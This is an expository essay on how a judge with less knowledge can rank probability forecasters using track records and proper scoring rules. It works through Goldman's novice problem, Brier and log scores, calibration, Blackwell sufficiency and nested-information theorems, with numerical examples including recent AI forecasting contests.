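# Can a less informed judge reliably rank forecasters who know more than it does?

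## The judge's problem and the terms it needs

Forecast evaluation is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists do it to find out whether a forecaster is any good, or which of several is best. The person comparing them doesn't need to be able to forecast. Someone who knows nothing about air pressure can write down each evening the chance of rain that two weather services give for the next day, note whether it rains, and after a year have a fair idea of which service to believe.

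The judge is whoever has to rank the forecasters, and it may know much less than they do. It helps to separate three tasks. Making a forecast takes evidence and the skill to weigh it. Checking the reasons behind someone else's forecast takes nearly as much, because a person who cannot read a pressure chart will not spot a mistake in one. Comparing forecasts with outcomes, such as a stated chance of rain with whether it rained, seems to take no expertise, only a record and some arithmetic.

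The psychologist Philip Tetlock relied on such records in research he began in the 1980s, after noticing that highly regarded cold war analysts disagreed about basic matters. As the economics columnist Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. The specialists did barely better than chance. Listening to their reasons would have been a poor way to learn this, because experts, like the large language models behind AI chatbots, are good at giving plausible reasons whether or not they are right.

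This problem is now practical. In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). People who choose between such systems will often be choosing between forecasters better than themselves, even though *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) still found no statistically significant difference between human professionals and the best bots.

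### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Philosophers have a version of the judge's problem that does not involve forecasting. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and called this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none he trusts enough to use, and he lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and has good eyesight. The difficulty is finding comparable checks for intellectual experts.

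Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually cannot evaluate the experts' arguments himself. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether they are true. He also cannot tell how well they support the conclusion. He can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, which Goldman accepts as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Fluency is a worse sign, because a well-coached witness can speak fluently without knowing the subject.

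A judge learns less from counting the experts who agree than one might expect. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word. Goldman uses the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He treats credentials as a kind of agreement between an expert and the authorities who certified that expert, so they have the same weakness.

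A novice can often learn about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a novice who knows whom to doubt still may not know who is better informed, and comparing two experts won't reveal a bias that their whole field shares.

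That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. A novice doesn't know enough to mark an expert's answers when they are given, but Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody at another. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will know. If somebody repeatedly gets such statements right while they are still esoteric, the novice can infer that this person has information or a method that he lacks, even if he never learns what the method is.

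This seems right, but it is less convincing for many forecasts. Goldman stresses that experts often pick a correct answer out of an enormous number of candidates, such as the one medicine among tens of thousands or the series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon, and nobody does that by luck. Forecasting questions tend to be yes-or-no, and flipping a coin gets about half of those right, so a forecaster must do well on a good many of them before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

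Goldman also admits that a novice seldom has a track record to consult. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to compile one for each expert witness. He thinks a few good records can help a great deal, because experts who have proved themselves can train and vouch for others, but he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### What the judge sees

A novice judging a forecasting contest is in a better position than a juror. The judge sees every forecast and knows that the forecaster made it before the event. At best, it also sees the outcomes. A question whose outcome is known and recorded is a *settled question*, and settled questions are the judge's only evidence.

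The judge does not see what the forecasters know. A forecaster's *information set* is everything it knows that bears on the question when it makes the forecast, such as satellite images, gossip from a ministry or a good memory for how similar cases usually turn out. The judge also never learns the true chance of the event. Afterwards it can see whether it rained, but not whether 70% was the right probability for that day.

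The forecasters should all answer the same questions. The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, argues that a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will come up has shown no skill, because a hit rate depends on how hard the questions are. A judge can compare forecasters with one another, but even that needs care. Harford notes that ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting skill, compares human answers from 2024 with AI answers to different questions, and relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

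### Scoring a probability

Goldman's experts are either right or wrong, but forecasters usually give a *probability forecast*, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) for how likely an event is. A single forecast of this kind is hard to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster wasn't exactly wrong, because events given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

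The usual remedy is a score that the judge averages over many questions. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, and good forecasts on later questions can still lower the average. The log score for that question is infinite, so the average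 stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term reaches its minimum, zero, only when q = p. Honest reporting is therefore the forecaster's only optimal strategy.

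A score can easily lack this property. Suppose the judge uses the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 80% then expects a score of 0.32 if it reports 80%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Since lower scores are better, it does best to exaggerate, and the judge receives forecasts that claim more certainty than the forecasters have.

Propriety concerns only honesty. The p in the proof is whatever the forecaster believes, so even a forecaster who knows almost nothing does best by reporting its beliefs. Showing that a proper score also ranks forecasters by knowledge takes a further argument.

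### Three forecasters with perfect calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, 70% happen. Calibration is desirable because a judge can take a calibrated forecaster's probabilities at face value. But as a small example shows, it is a poor guide to how much the forecaster knows, so it can't replace scores.

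Suppose three forecasters predict a long series of events, half of which happen. Forecaster A has a signal that marks half the events "likely" and the other half "unlikely". Events marked "likely" happen 80% of the time and those marked "unlikely" happen 20% of the time, so A says 80% or 20% accordingly. Forecaster B sees a copy of A's signal in which random error has flipped a third of the marks. Forecaster C has no signal and knows only that half the events happen, so it always says 50%.

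What should B say? Over 600 questions B's copy will point to "likely" on about 300. On 200 of these A's signal agrees, and 160 of those events happen. On the other 100 the copy is wrong, and only 20 happen. That makes 180 out of 300, so B is justified in saying 60%, and by the same reasoning 40% when its copy points to "unlikely". The expected record of all three looks like this:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Events that happen | Frequency |
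|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| A | 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| B | 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| B | 40% | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| C | 50% | 600 | 300 | 50% |

In every row the frequency equals the forecast, so all three forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A judge who looked only at calibration would have to declare a tie. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would want A's forecasts, and would learn nothing from C's that they couldn't learn from past years' weather.

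The Brier score does separate them. A's average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, B's is 0.24, and C's is 0.25. The more a forecaster knows, the lower (better) the score, and a theorem explains why this doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

### What "reliably" could mean

Whether the judge can reliably rank A above C depends on what "reliably" means, and it could mean at least three things.

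The weakest requirement is that the ranking be right on average over an unlimited supply of questions. An expected score of 0.16 against 0.25 meets it, and a judge who could keep settling questions forever would be certain to rank A first eventually.

Real judges have a limited number of questions, so one might instead require the ranking to be right with high probability on a finite sample. On a single question, C scores better than A whenever A's signal misleads it, which happens one time in five. Over three questions, C still comes out ahead about one time in ten. B and C are much harder to tell apart because their expected scores differ by only 0.01.

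This can happen in real contests too. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the bot that came third in spring 2026 had dropped to fortieth partway through the summer contest. Luck is an obvious possible explanation, though it may not be the only one. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the company that built that bot, likened recent AI successes in such tournaments to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

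The hardest requirement is to rank forecasters correctly even when they game the test. The calculations above all assume that A, B and C report what they believe. A *strategic forecaster* instead chooses its forecasts to do well on the test, regardless of what it knows. This can be very easy if the judge checks only calibration. On events that happen half the time, a forecaster who has done no work can copy C by saying 50% for every event and pass with a perfect record.

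## What "better informed" means and why outcomes can reveal it

The Brier score ranked A above B and B above C, which is also the order of how much they know. Proving that this was no accident requires a definition of "better informed" that does not mention scores, because otherwise the proof would be circular. Counting the facts each forecaster knows would not work, because a forecaster may know many things about the atmosphere that have no bearing on whether it rains tomorrow. Statisticians found a workable definition around 1950, while thinking about experiments.

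### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on some unknown state of the world. In a blood test, for example, the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease, and a positive result is more likely if she does. Blackwell compared experiments in two ways to determine when one is better than another.

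One way to compare two tests is by how useful their results are for making decisions. Suppose a doctor sees a test result, chooses a treatment, and then suffers a loss that depends on the treatment and on whether the patient was ill. Blackwell counts one test as *more informative* than another if, in every problem of this kind, the doctor can achieve with the first test any expected losses she can achieve with the second. This is a very demanding comparison because it covers every possible set of actions and losses, including ones that nobody will ever face.

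The other way is to ask whether someone could fake the poor test's results using only the good test's. The good test is *sufficient* for the poor one if a person who has only the good test's results, and doesn't know who is sick, can scramble them at random so that they match the poor test's frequencies exactly, both among sick patients and among healthy ones. In this sense a sharp photograph is sufficient for a blurred one, because anybody can blur a photograph.

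Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. He also proved the converse for two possible states, as in a yes-or-no question. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to more states for experiments with finitely many possible results, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction on results. So one experiment is at least as useful as another for every purpose exactly when the other is a blurred version of it. This ranking is now called the Blackwell order.

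### B is A with noise added

A forecaster fits this definition of an experiment too. The unknown state is whether the event will happen, and the result is the forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, used this to compare two weather forecasters who each state a chance of rain every day, an approach they had begun to publish the year before. Forecaster A is sufficient for forecaster B if some random rule turns A's forecasts into forecasts with the same statistics as B's. In symbols, for each forecast y that B makes,

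f_B(y | outcome) = Σ h(y | x) f_A(x | outcome).

Here f_A(x | outcome) is how often A says x when that outcome occurs, f_B is the same for B, and h(y | x) is the chance that the rule turns x into y. The sum runs over all of A's forecasts. The same h must apply to both outcomes because whoever uses the rule doesn't know yet whether it will rain.

The A and B of the running example satisfy this. Take the rule that flips A's signal one time in three: when A says 80%, say 60% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3, and when A says 20%, do the reverse. Before events that happen, A says 80% four times in five, so the rule produces a forecast of 60% with probability

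0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

Before events that don't happen, the probability is

0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4.

B's record over 600 questions shows the same frequencies. B forecast 60% for 180 of the 300 events that happened and for 120 of the 300 that did not. To imitate C, the rule replaces every forecast with 50%.

No one can turn B's forecasts into A's. B forecasts either 60% or 40% on every question, and the event happens 60% of the time when B forecasts 60% and 40% of the time when B forecasts 40%. If someone relabels the questions using only B's forecasts, the event will still happen on between 40% and 60% of the questions with any given label, so no label can identify a group in which it happens 80% of the time.

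DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes the rule as passing A's forecast through a "noisy channel". He warns that the rule only produces forecasts that are right and wrong in the same proportions as B's, and doesn't recover what B said on Tuesday.

DeGroot and Fienberg show that when two forecasters are calibrated, the one who is sufficient for the other is, roughly, the one whose forecasts lie closer to 0% and 100%. A forecaster who always states the base rate, as C does, is at one end of the scale, and one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the other. This comparison works only for calibrated forecasters, since anyone can make extreme forecasts.

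### Why every decision-maker prefers A

Suppose someone has a plan for using B's forecasts, such as cancelling a picnic at 60% and going ahead at 40%. If she receives A's forecasts instead, she can use a die roll to turn each one into an imitation of B's and follow the same plan. The imitations have the same statistics as B's forecasts both when it rains and when it doesn't, so her expected losses are the same and she can't be worse off with A. Usually she can do better by using A's forecasts directly. The argument holds whatever she stands to lose, so it applies equally to a surgeon and a gambler. In DeGroot's words, A is preferable "regardless of your utility function", meaning whatever you value.

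A farmer's decision gives an idea of the amounts. Say that frost comes on half of all nights, that it does 100 euros' worth of damage to an uncovered crop, and that covering the crop prevents the damage. The farmer covers whenever the forecast chance of frost, multiplied by 100 euros, exceeds the cost of covering. His expected cost per night is then:

| Cost of covering | Using A | Using B | Using C |
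|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 45 |

If covers cost 30 euros and he uses A's forecasts, he covers on the half of nights when A says 80% and accepts a 20% risk of losing 100 euros on the other half, so he spends or loses an average of 15 + 10 = 25 euros a night. With B's forecasts he covers every night, because even a 40% risk means an expected loss of 40 euros, so B is worth no more to him than C. If covers cost only 10 euros, he should use them every night, whoever is forecasting. So "prefers A" means that A is never worse for anybody and is better for somebody.

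The farmer's costs are one way to score forecasters. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that every decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, in which a forecast's score is the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The philosopher Pruss (2025), in *And one more post on comparing experiments*, notes that every proper scoring rule also corresponds to a decision problem, so Blackwell's work on decisions is also a theory of accuracy. If forecasters A and B are calibrated, every decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B exactly when A's expected score is at least as good as B's under every proper scoring rule.

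The table also shows why it matters whether a score is *strictly* proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score. The farmer with 30-euro covers does the same thing at 40% as at 60%, so his losses cannot separate B from C, while the Brier and log scores can because they are strictly proper.

Because the Blackwell order requires every decision-maker to agree, it leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. For example, a specialist might be certain, and right, about one night in five and say 50% on the rest. The farmer with 10-euro covers does better with the specialist than with A, because he can safely leave the crop uncovered on nights when the specialist rules out frost, and his cost falls to 9 euros. With 45-euro covers, he pays 40.5 euros using the specialist and only 32.5 using A. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) adds that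 the order applies only to perfectly calibrated predictors and does not measure how much more informative one is than another. A score is useful because it ranks any two forecasters and measures the gap between them.

### Splitting a score into its parts

One can separate the part of a forecaster's score that comes from information from the parts that don't. Sort a forecaster's questions into groups by what it said, so that all the 80% forecasts are together, and so on. Suppose that in one group it said q and the event happened with frequency f. By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the average score in the group is

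(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

The squared term is the penalty for miscalibration. What remains, averaged over all the groups, is the *refinement score*, the Brier score that the forecaster would have if someone replaced each of its forecasts with the right frequency. Now let b be the overall base rate. The average of f over all questions is b, so the average of f(1 − f) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². Putting the pieces together,

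Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (f − b)² + average of (q − f)²

= uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster. Half the events in the example happen, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Resolution* measures how well a forecaster's forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A's groups have frequencies of 80% and 20%, each 0.3 from the base rate, so A's resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. B's is 0.1² = 0.01 and C's is zero.

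| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

If a forecaster with A's signal were overconfident and said 95% and 5%, its resolution would still be 0.09, because it would sort the cases the same way. Miscalibration would add 0.15² = 0.0225 to its score, bringing it to 0.1825. Someone who had watched it long enough could correct this by reading "95%" as 80%, and DeGroot and Fienberg show that such recalibration improves any strictly proper score. Recalibration can't repair a lack of resolution, because C's forecasts contain no information to recover. This is why Foster and Hart say in *Calibeating* that it is the refinement score that "attests to 'expertise'".

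The log score splits in the same way. Uncertainty is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, and resolution is 0.193 for A and 0.020 for B. A's advantage over C is nearly ten times B's, compared with nine times under the Brier score, but the ranking is the same.

DeGroot and Fienberg had proved that every proper score for yes-or-no events splits into calibration and refinement. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part split to every strictly proper score and to questions with any finite number of answers, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine. In his version, uncertainty is the expected score of a forecaster who always gives the base rates, and resolution and miscalibration are average *divergences*. A divergence is how much worse the expected score gets when a forecaster states one probability and another is correct. For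 the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the two.

Bröcker then proved that a forecaster who is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution. His proof also gives the size of the lead. If both are calibrated, and each of the less refined forecasts equals the average of the other forecaster's on the occasions when it is made, the lead is the average divergence between the two sets of forecasts. One can check this on A and B. Their forecasts are 20 percentage points apart two times in three and 40 points apart the rest of the time, so the average squared difference is

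2/3 × 0.04 + 1/3 × 0.16 = 0.08,

which is exactly the gap between 0.24 and 0.16. Two such forecasters can tie only if they never disagree.

### From knowing more to scoring better

Sufficiency compares people's forecasts, but the judge's question was about what they know. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, start from that knowledge.

A forecaster is *ideal* if it always reports the probability that its information supports. Two forecasters have *nested* information if one knows everything the other knows, and possibly more. Holzmann and Eulert prove that if two ideal forecasters have nested information, the better informed one has at least as good an expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Their expected scores are equal only if their forecasts are the same with probability 1.

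The proof is short enough to give in outline.

1. Pick an occasion and hold fixed everything that the better informed forecaster knows. Let p be the probability that this knowledge supports. The forecaster is ideal, so it reports p.
2. The other forecaster reports some number q. It works q out from things that the better informed forecaster also knows, so fixing that knowledge has fixed q as well.
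3. On occasions that look like this one to the better informed forecaster, the event happens with probability p. Because the score is strictly proper, reporting p then has a better expected score than reporting q, unless q equals p. Under the Brier score the advantage is (q − p)².
4. Average over all the occasions that can arise. The better informed forecaster is never behind on any of them in expectation, so it is not behind overall, and it is ahead if the two forecasts differ with any positive probability.

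Step 2 requires nested information. If the less informed forecaster had a clue the other lacked, q could vary while the other's knowledge stayed fixed. Step 3 would then fail, because learning q might show that p was no longer the right probability.

For the argument to hold, the better informed forecaster has to use its information well, but the less informed one doesn't. Holzmann and Eulert derive their result from a more general one, that the ideal forecast beats every other forecast anyone could compute from the same information, sensible or not. A less informed forecaster who is also overconfident or careless loses by more.

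For the judge's purposes, A has to know only the part of B's information that bears on the question. B's copy of the signal also contains random errors that A has never seen. If A were shown the copy, it would still say 80% or 20%, because given A's own signal, the errors have nothing to do with whether the event happens. Holzmann and Eulert prove that extra information leaves the expected score unchanged exactly when it is irrelevant in this way. A therefore has the same expected score as a forecaster who sees both the signal and the copy, and so knows everything B knows.

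But nested information is a stronger condition than sufficiency. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who only ever forecast 25% or 75%. Their individual records have the same statistics, so each is sufficient for the other. But the outcome depends on whether they agree, so a person who hears both forecasts knows for certain what will happen. Each expert lacks vital information that the other has, and a judge can't detect this from their separate scores. So when one forecaster scores better than another, the judge can't conclude that it can ignore the worse one.

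Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) also prove much the same result, as a lemma in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, a paper on designing payments for crowdworkers. They assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, which is one way to ensure that forecasts differ only because forecasters have different information.

A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates the theorem for forecasts of when an event will happen. Three invented forecasters, LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli and HighInfoHannah, make ideal use of their information, and each has everything the previous one has and more. PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar have all of Hannah's information but distort their forecasts. Two strictly proper scores, one of them the log score, ranked Lucy, Muli and Hannah correctly by how much they knew and placed Hannah above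 both Penny and Omar. A third score, which is not proper, ranked Penny first, so a judge using it would have picked a forecaster who was consistently too pessimistic.

### What the judge needs to know

The proof is about the forecasters' knowledge, but the judge doesn't need that knowledge to use the result. It can calculate A's Brier score without knowing what A's signal is or whether A has one, and it can ignore the kind of argument that Goldman's novice couldn't follow.

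The judge also doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster is better informed. Suppose it knows only that one of the two knows everything the other does. If A has the strictly better expected score, A must be the better informed one, because an ideal forecaster with more information never has a worse expected score.

### The premises

That inference depends on several assumptions built into the running example. If all six of the following premises hold, the judge can conclude with high confidence that the forecaster with the better average score is better informed.

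1. The better informed forecaster makes ideal use of its information. This fails if it has excellent evidence and weighs it badly, and Holzmann and Eulert themselves call it a "rather strong" assumption that such errors are small enough to ignore.
2. The forecasters have nested information. This fails if, say, one of them has satellite images and the other has a cousin in the ministry, and different proper scores may then produce different rankings even with unlimited data, as they may for any imperfect forecasters (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).
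3. The forecasters make an honest effort to predict the events and report what they believe. This fails if a forecaster wants something other than a good expected score, such as attention or first prize, and DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to suppose that forecasters do want to maximise their expected scores.
4. The forecasters answer the same questions. This fails if one of them can skip the hard ones.
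5. There are enough questions for average scores to settle close to their expected values. This fails in a short contest, and it can also fail in a long one if conditions change so much that the early questions are a poor guide to the later ones.
6. The judge records the outcomes truly. This fails if the events lie too far in the future, if the judge can't tell what happened, or if somebody falsifies the record.

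The judge can partly control several of these by setting everyone the same questions, keeping the contest open for longer and double-checking the outcomes. It has much less control over how well the forecasters use what they know. It can catch some failures, because Bröcker proves that a forecaster who reports the probability its information supports is always calibrated, so a badly calibrated record is evidence that a forecaster isn't doing this. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has used everything it knows. A forecaster might receive A's signal, misread it one time in three, and know how often this happens. It would then say 60% or 40%, and its record would look exactly like B's. The judge would correctly rank its forecasts below A's, but would be wrong to conclude that it had less information than A.

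## When the forecasters know different things or use their knowledge badly

The theorem of Holzmann and Eulert does not cover two forecasters who each know something the other doesn't. Suppose again that half of all events happen. Forecaster P has a weak clue about every question and always says 70% or 30%. Forecaster Q knows the answer to 14% of the questions and nothing about the rest. It says 100% or 0%, equally often, when it knows, and 50% when it doesn't. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both make ideal use of what they know. These are their expected scores:

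| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Q | 0.215 | 0.596 |

P has the better expected Brier score, and Q has the better expected log score. Because these are expected values, the disagreement is not due to luck, and a judge with a million settled questions would only become more certain of it.

Each forecaster could learn from the other. Q knows that the answer is no on some of the questions where P says 70%, and P has a useful clue about most of the questions where Q can only say 50%.

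### A proper score as a sum of decisions

The farmer from the frost example helps to explain why the two scores disagree. Let θ be the cost of covering as a share of the 100 euros' worth of damage that frost does, so that he covers whenever the forecast chance of frost is above θ. He can go wrong in two ways. If he covers and no frost comes, he has wasted θ. If he doesn't cover and frost comes, he is worse off by 1 − θ, the damage minus what he saved on covers. The *elementary score* at threshold θ charges the forecaster exactly these amounts:

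S_θ(p, no event) = θ if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

S_θ(p, event) = 1 − θ if p ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise.

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, Schervish (1989) showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these elementary scores over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Proper scores therefore differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold.

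The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. To check this, suppose the forecast is p and the event doesn't happen. Each threshold θ below p adds a penalty of θ before weighting, and integrating 2θ from 0 to p gives p², which is the Brier score. If the event does happen, each threshold from p upwards adds a penalty of 1 − θ before weighting, and the weighted total is (1 − p)². The log score uses the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)). When the event doesn't happen, the total is the integral of 1/(1 − θ) from 0 to p, which is −ln(1 − p), the log score.

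The table gives the farmer's average extra cost per night, in euros, compared with that of a farmer who always knew whether frost was coming. The last two columns give the weight each score gives his threshold.

| Cost of covering | Extra cost using P | Extra cost using Q | Brier weight | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
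| 70 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2 | 11.1 |

This is the same trade-off as between A and the specialist who was certain about one night in five. When covers cost 10 euros, only Q's forecasts ever give the farmer a reason to leave the crop uncovered. When they cost 50 euros, P's weak clue is useful every night, while Q leaves him unsure on 86% of nights.

P is the better forecaster for farmers whose covers cost between about 35 and 65 euros, and Q is better for everyone else. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so P's large lead in the middle narrowly outweighs Q's small lead on either side. The log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, which puts Q ahead.

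This can happen even without the log score, whose weights grow without limit towards 0% and 100%. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart give an example with only bounded scores. One of their two calibrated forecasters says 80% or 20%, as A does. The other is certain and right on 40% of questions and says 50% on the rest. The partly certain forecaster wins on the Brier score, by 0.15 to 0.16 (Foster and Hart use a version of the score that is twice as large). They then apply the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of p² + (1 − p)². It weights thresholds near 50% almost three times as heavily as those near 0% or 100%, and the forecaster who says 80% or 20% wins, by 0.1754 to 0.1757. The gap is tiny, but it never closes because the pattern of outcomes in the example repeats forever.

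### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

A judge that doesn't want to choose one set of weights can compare the forecasters at every threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold, which they called a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, the forecaster with the lower curve scores better under every proper score, because no proper score gives any threshold a negative weight.

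A's curve matches B's below 20% and above 80% and is lower everywhere in between, so no proper score can put B ahead. The curves of P and Q cross twice, near 35% and 65%. For yes-or-no questions, each curve is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so the judge can check for crossings by comparing the curves just below and just above each value that a forecaster has used.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) plots these curves for one-day forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat those of the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold, so anyone choosing between the two should use the American ones, whatever the purpose. The Korean forecasts are harder to rank against a set from Trinity College Dublin. They had the better Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193,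 but their log score was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Dublin, because they had given zero probability to something that happened. Dublin's forecasts did better at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones above 50%.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when a judge can rule out such disagreements. He considered forecasts of an average, which include probabilities, since a probability is the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. He proved that the ranking by squared error holds under every other score that rewards honest forecasts of the average, provided that three conditions are met:

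- the forecasters have nested information;
- their models are correct;
- their models contain no error from having been fitted to limited data.

If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on which score is used. Few if any working forecasters are likely to satisfy the last condition, and Patton concludes that in realistic settings sensitivity to the score is "the norm, not the exception".

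Patton's main example is US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The ranking switched when he used scores that penalise errors in one direction more heavily, even though an honest forecaster would report the same number under all of them. But when he compared individual professionals, some pairs kept their order across a range of scores. A judge can therefore try several scores to see whether a particular ranking depends on the choice.

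### The overconfident expert

P and Q are close on both scores, but scores can disagree much more when a forecaster uses its knowledge badly. For example, an expert might have A's signal but say 99% where A says 80%, and 1% where A says 20%. This expert knows everything relevant that B knows, so the premise of nested information holds and only the premise of ideal use fails.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
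|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident expert | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| B | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The expert comfortably beats B on the Brier score but loses even to C on the log score. One time in five, the expert gave only a 1% probability to what happened, and each of these misses adds 4.61 to its total log score. The Brier penalty for a miss is at most 1, so the expert would still beat B, with a score of 0.20, if it said 100% and 0%. On the log score, it falls behind B once it claims more than about 96%.

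Both results reflect real differences in how useful the forecasts are. Suppose a farmer with 5-euro covers trusts the expert's stated probabilities. He leaves his crop uncovered whenever the expert says 1%, but frost comes on a fifth of those nights, and he spends or loses an average of 12.50 euros a night. With B's forecasts he would cover every night and pay 5 euros. A farmer with 50-euro covers, however, spends or loses an average of 35 euros a night using the expert and 45 using B, because he would make the same decision whether the expert said 80% or 99%.

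A forecaster who knows more does not always lose its lead by misusing that knowledge. In the simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar both distorted the information that HighInfoHannah used well. On one strictly proper score, where lower is better, Hannah scored 0.495, Penny 0.576 and Omar 1.001. ModInfoMuli, who had less information than the other three but used it ideally, scored 0.949. Penny therefore kept most of the lead that Hannah had over Muli, but Omar fell behind Muli.

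### Reading "99%" as 80%

A judge who wants to know which forecaster has better information, rather than whose numbers to take at face value, can recalibrate the forecasts before comparing them. As with the earlier forecaster who said 95% and 5%, the judge replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among cases given that forecast, so "99%" becomes 80% and "1%" becomes 20%. The expert's expected Brier score then falls to about 0.16 and its log score to about 0.50, the same as A's.

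Recalibration can reverse a ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrated the solar flare forecasts in a similar way, merging neighbouring groups so that a higher forecast never received a lower frequency. The Dublin forecasts' Brier score improved from 0.193 to 0.159, while the Korean forecasts' score improved only from 0.184 to 0.177. The Dublin forecasts had been better at separating flare days from quiet days, but their miscalibration had obscured this. After the correction, Dublin is also ahead on the log score.

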